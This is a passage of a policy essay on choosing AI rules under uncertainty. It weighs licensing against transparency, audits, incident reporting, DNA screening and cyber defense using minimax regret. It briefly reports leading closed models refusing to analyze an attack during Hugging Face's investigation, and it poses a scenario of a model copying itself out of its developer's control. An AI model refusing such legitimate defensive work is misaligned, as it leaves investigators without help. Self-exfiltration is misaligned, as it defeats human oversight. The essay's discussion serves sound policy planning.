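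If licensing backfires, transparency with resilience has the best score under high risk, −40. Its only regret is then the one point it loses to the hands-off policy under low risk, so it ranks first. In this comparison, whether transparency with resilience is robust depends on what licensing can achieve, not on how dangerous AI is, so people who agree about the danger still need evidence about whether restrictions work.

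With the other scores unchanged, transparency with resilience has a smaller regret than licensing whenever licensing scores below −34 under high risk, so licensing can be the worse choice even if it does no active harm. To be the better choice, licensing must improve the high-risk result by more than 6 points, the most it loses if the risk is low.

A policymaker using the maximin rule, which compares policies only by their worst outcomes, would prefer licensing even at −39, giving up 5 points in the low-risk case to gain one point over −40. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

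A weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each column is to be right. If licensing works, the hands-off policy has the best average score when the chance that the high-risk column is right is below about 1.6%, transparency with resilience is best between 1.6% and 20%, and licensing is best above 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would therefore do best on average with transparency with resilience, even though licensing is the minimax regret choice.

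Officials may be able to use these limits without agreeing on one probability. In a May 2026 brief, CSET recommends separating how far the evidence supports a claim from how far it leaves the claim possible. For example, if we can see that one side of a die has a star and two don't, but the other three are hidden, the evidence supports a 1/6 chance of rolling a star but allows a chance as high as 4/6. If officials could similarly establish that the chance of the high-risk case was between 2% and 15%, transparency with resilience would have the best average score throughout that range.

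### Four measures both sides can support

A no-regret policy is worth having even if catastrophic risk is low. In the table, transparency with resilience is only a low-regret policy, because it does slightly worse than the hands-off policy when the risk is low. Real packages of this kind contain both no-regret and low-regret measures, so it helps to consider each measure separately.

**Audits** let an optimist check companies' claims without giving officials a veto over products. For a pessimist, they might catch a company that hides a dangerous result or neglects its own safety rules. They need not be expensive by the industry's standards. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty could begin when a company spends $1 billion on AI over three years. At a hypothetical $5 million a year, audits would take 1.5% of that budget. Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets and model weights to outsiders.

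The best evidence on audits comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

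AI auditors have a harder job because nobody can measure a model's danger as directly as smoke from a chimney. But the experiment still gives reason to worry about the White House accord, under which each AI company chooses its own auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, whether catastrophic risk is high or low.

Incident reporting would give optimists the evidence of actual harm that they ask for before accepting stricter rules, and it might give pessimists an early warning. Companies would have to investigate and write up each incident, and a careless report could expose a flaw to attackers before anyone had fixed it. Heavy penalties for honest reports might also discourage companies from looking for incidents.

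Some evidence suggests that compulsory disclosure changes behavior. American state laws require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked, and in 2011 Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated that these laws had reduced identity theft caused by such leaks by about 6%. But reporting systems miss a great deal. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that the typical system for reporting side effects from medicines missed 94% of them. A low number of AI incident reports would therefore be poor evidence of safety unless auditors could also search companies' logs.

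Biosecurity screening of DNA orders works against attackers whether or not they use AI, so the case for it doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. Suppliers and laboratories bear most of the burden.

Screening can fail badly in practice. In 2023, a team that included MIT's Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with the FBI's approval, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Repeating that test would be a cheap way to find out whether the new federal policy has improved screening. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how many of them screening prevents. Screening also does nothing about dangers that don't involve biology, so a pessimist should regard it as protection against one route to catastrophe.

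**Cyber defense** is the clearest no-regret measure of the four. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, about two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Better maintenance would have helped even though no AI was involved. It would also leave fewer flaws for an AI agent to exploit, though a far more capable system might find flaws nobody knows about.

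Basic protection against cyberattacks can be cheap. Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme that covers precautions such as firewalls and prompt updates, charges the smallest organizations a few hundred pounds, although making the necessary changes can add much more. The British government says that organizations with these precautions make 92% fewer insurance claims. That figure probably exaggerates the effect, because careful organizations are more likely to join the scheme. A government could get a better estimate by offering randomly chosen hospitals help with these precautions and comparing them with the rest.

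### Why agreement doesn't produce action

Governments have adopted few of these measures, even though they should appeal to both optimists and pessimists. Mengesha attributes this to incentives. Everyone benefits when society can absorb a failure, but only some companies and agencies pay for the preparation, so each has a reason to leave it to others. Companies also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published commitment limits what they can do later.

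Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which players had to pool enough contributions to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

Mengesha proposes a registry of responses. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans. Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

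Such a registry could have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face learned midway through its investigation that leading closed models would refuse to analyze the attack. A practice exercise could have revealed this problem beforehand. The same preparation would be useful against human criminals, which gives optimists a reason to support it. But nobody has tried the registry for AI, and it would cover only the kinds of failure someone had thought to include.

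RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* adds that this work should not wait, because people have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it happens. The joint paper and the Federation of American Scientists recommend building government expertise for similar reasons.

### Policies that cannot be robust

Releasing the strongest models openly is a good policy only if the risk is low, because nobody can recall a model that turns out to be catastrophically dangerous. Even a staged release offers no protection once the weights are public. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves do not include open release among their no-regret policies.

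A permanent worldwide ban on more capable AI, by contrast, might prevent a catastrophe if alignment is nearly impossible. But if AI is a normal technology, the ban would give up decades of benefits and require intrusive enforcement for nothing. A temporary restriction with a credible end date is less extreme, though Matthew Barnett's doubts about such dates apply here too.

Optimists and pessimists also disagree about some technical safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor object to removing dangerous knowledge from models and to preventing customers from retraining them, because they want the people closest to each use to have control. Pessimists may see both safeguards as sensible barriers. The Federation of American Scientists' package of robust policies includes delays and restrictions on capabilities that favor attackers, so even a list written for several possible futures can contain something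 one side rejects.

Some developers could try to make a model safer by giving it more private information, such as a user's search history, so that it can judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that this would give AI more access and responsibility. Pessimists who fear losing control of AI might share this objection.

### Too weak, or the first step to licensing

Pessimists can object that a policy with small regret may still end in disaster. When licensing backfires in the table, transparency with resilience has a largest regret of only 1, but its score under high risk is still −40. The rule picks the best available option, which may not be good enough. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and exceed the limits Narayanan and Kapoor assume. Audits would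 offer little protection against such a system if auditors could no longer understand it.

In July 2026, eight months after the joint paper, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called the least bad plan it knew of. Its forecasters supported the shared measures but still looked for something more. The political danger for them is that a legislature, having passed a transparency law, may consider the problem solved and refuse to return to it. One remedy is to include an if-then rule in the same law, so that a specified finding by the auditors triggers stricter duties without a new vote.

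That remedy would alarm many optimists, who fear that the agreed measures will make licensing more likely. Dean Ball feared this when President Trump ordered voluntary testing.

The fear is reasonable, but it would make the agreed measures equivalent to licensing only if they were certain to turn into it. If there is a 50% chance that transparency with resilience turns into strict licensing, its average score under low risk falls from 9 to 6.5, halfway to licensing's 4. Its regret rises from 1 to 3.5, still well below licensing's 6.

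Legislators can make a slide toward licensing less likely by giving the agency no power to block a release and requiring a new vote to add that power. A future legislature could still change the law, but it would have several years of audits and incident reports to consult. Those records might strengthen the case for licensing, or they might show that companies were fixing problems without it, evidence that optimists would otherwise find hard to produce.
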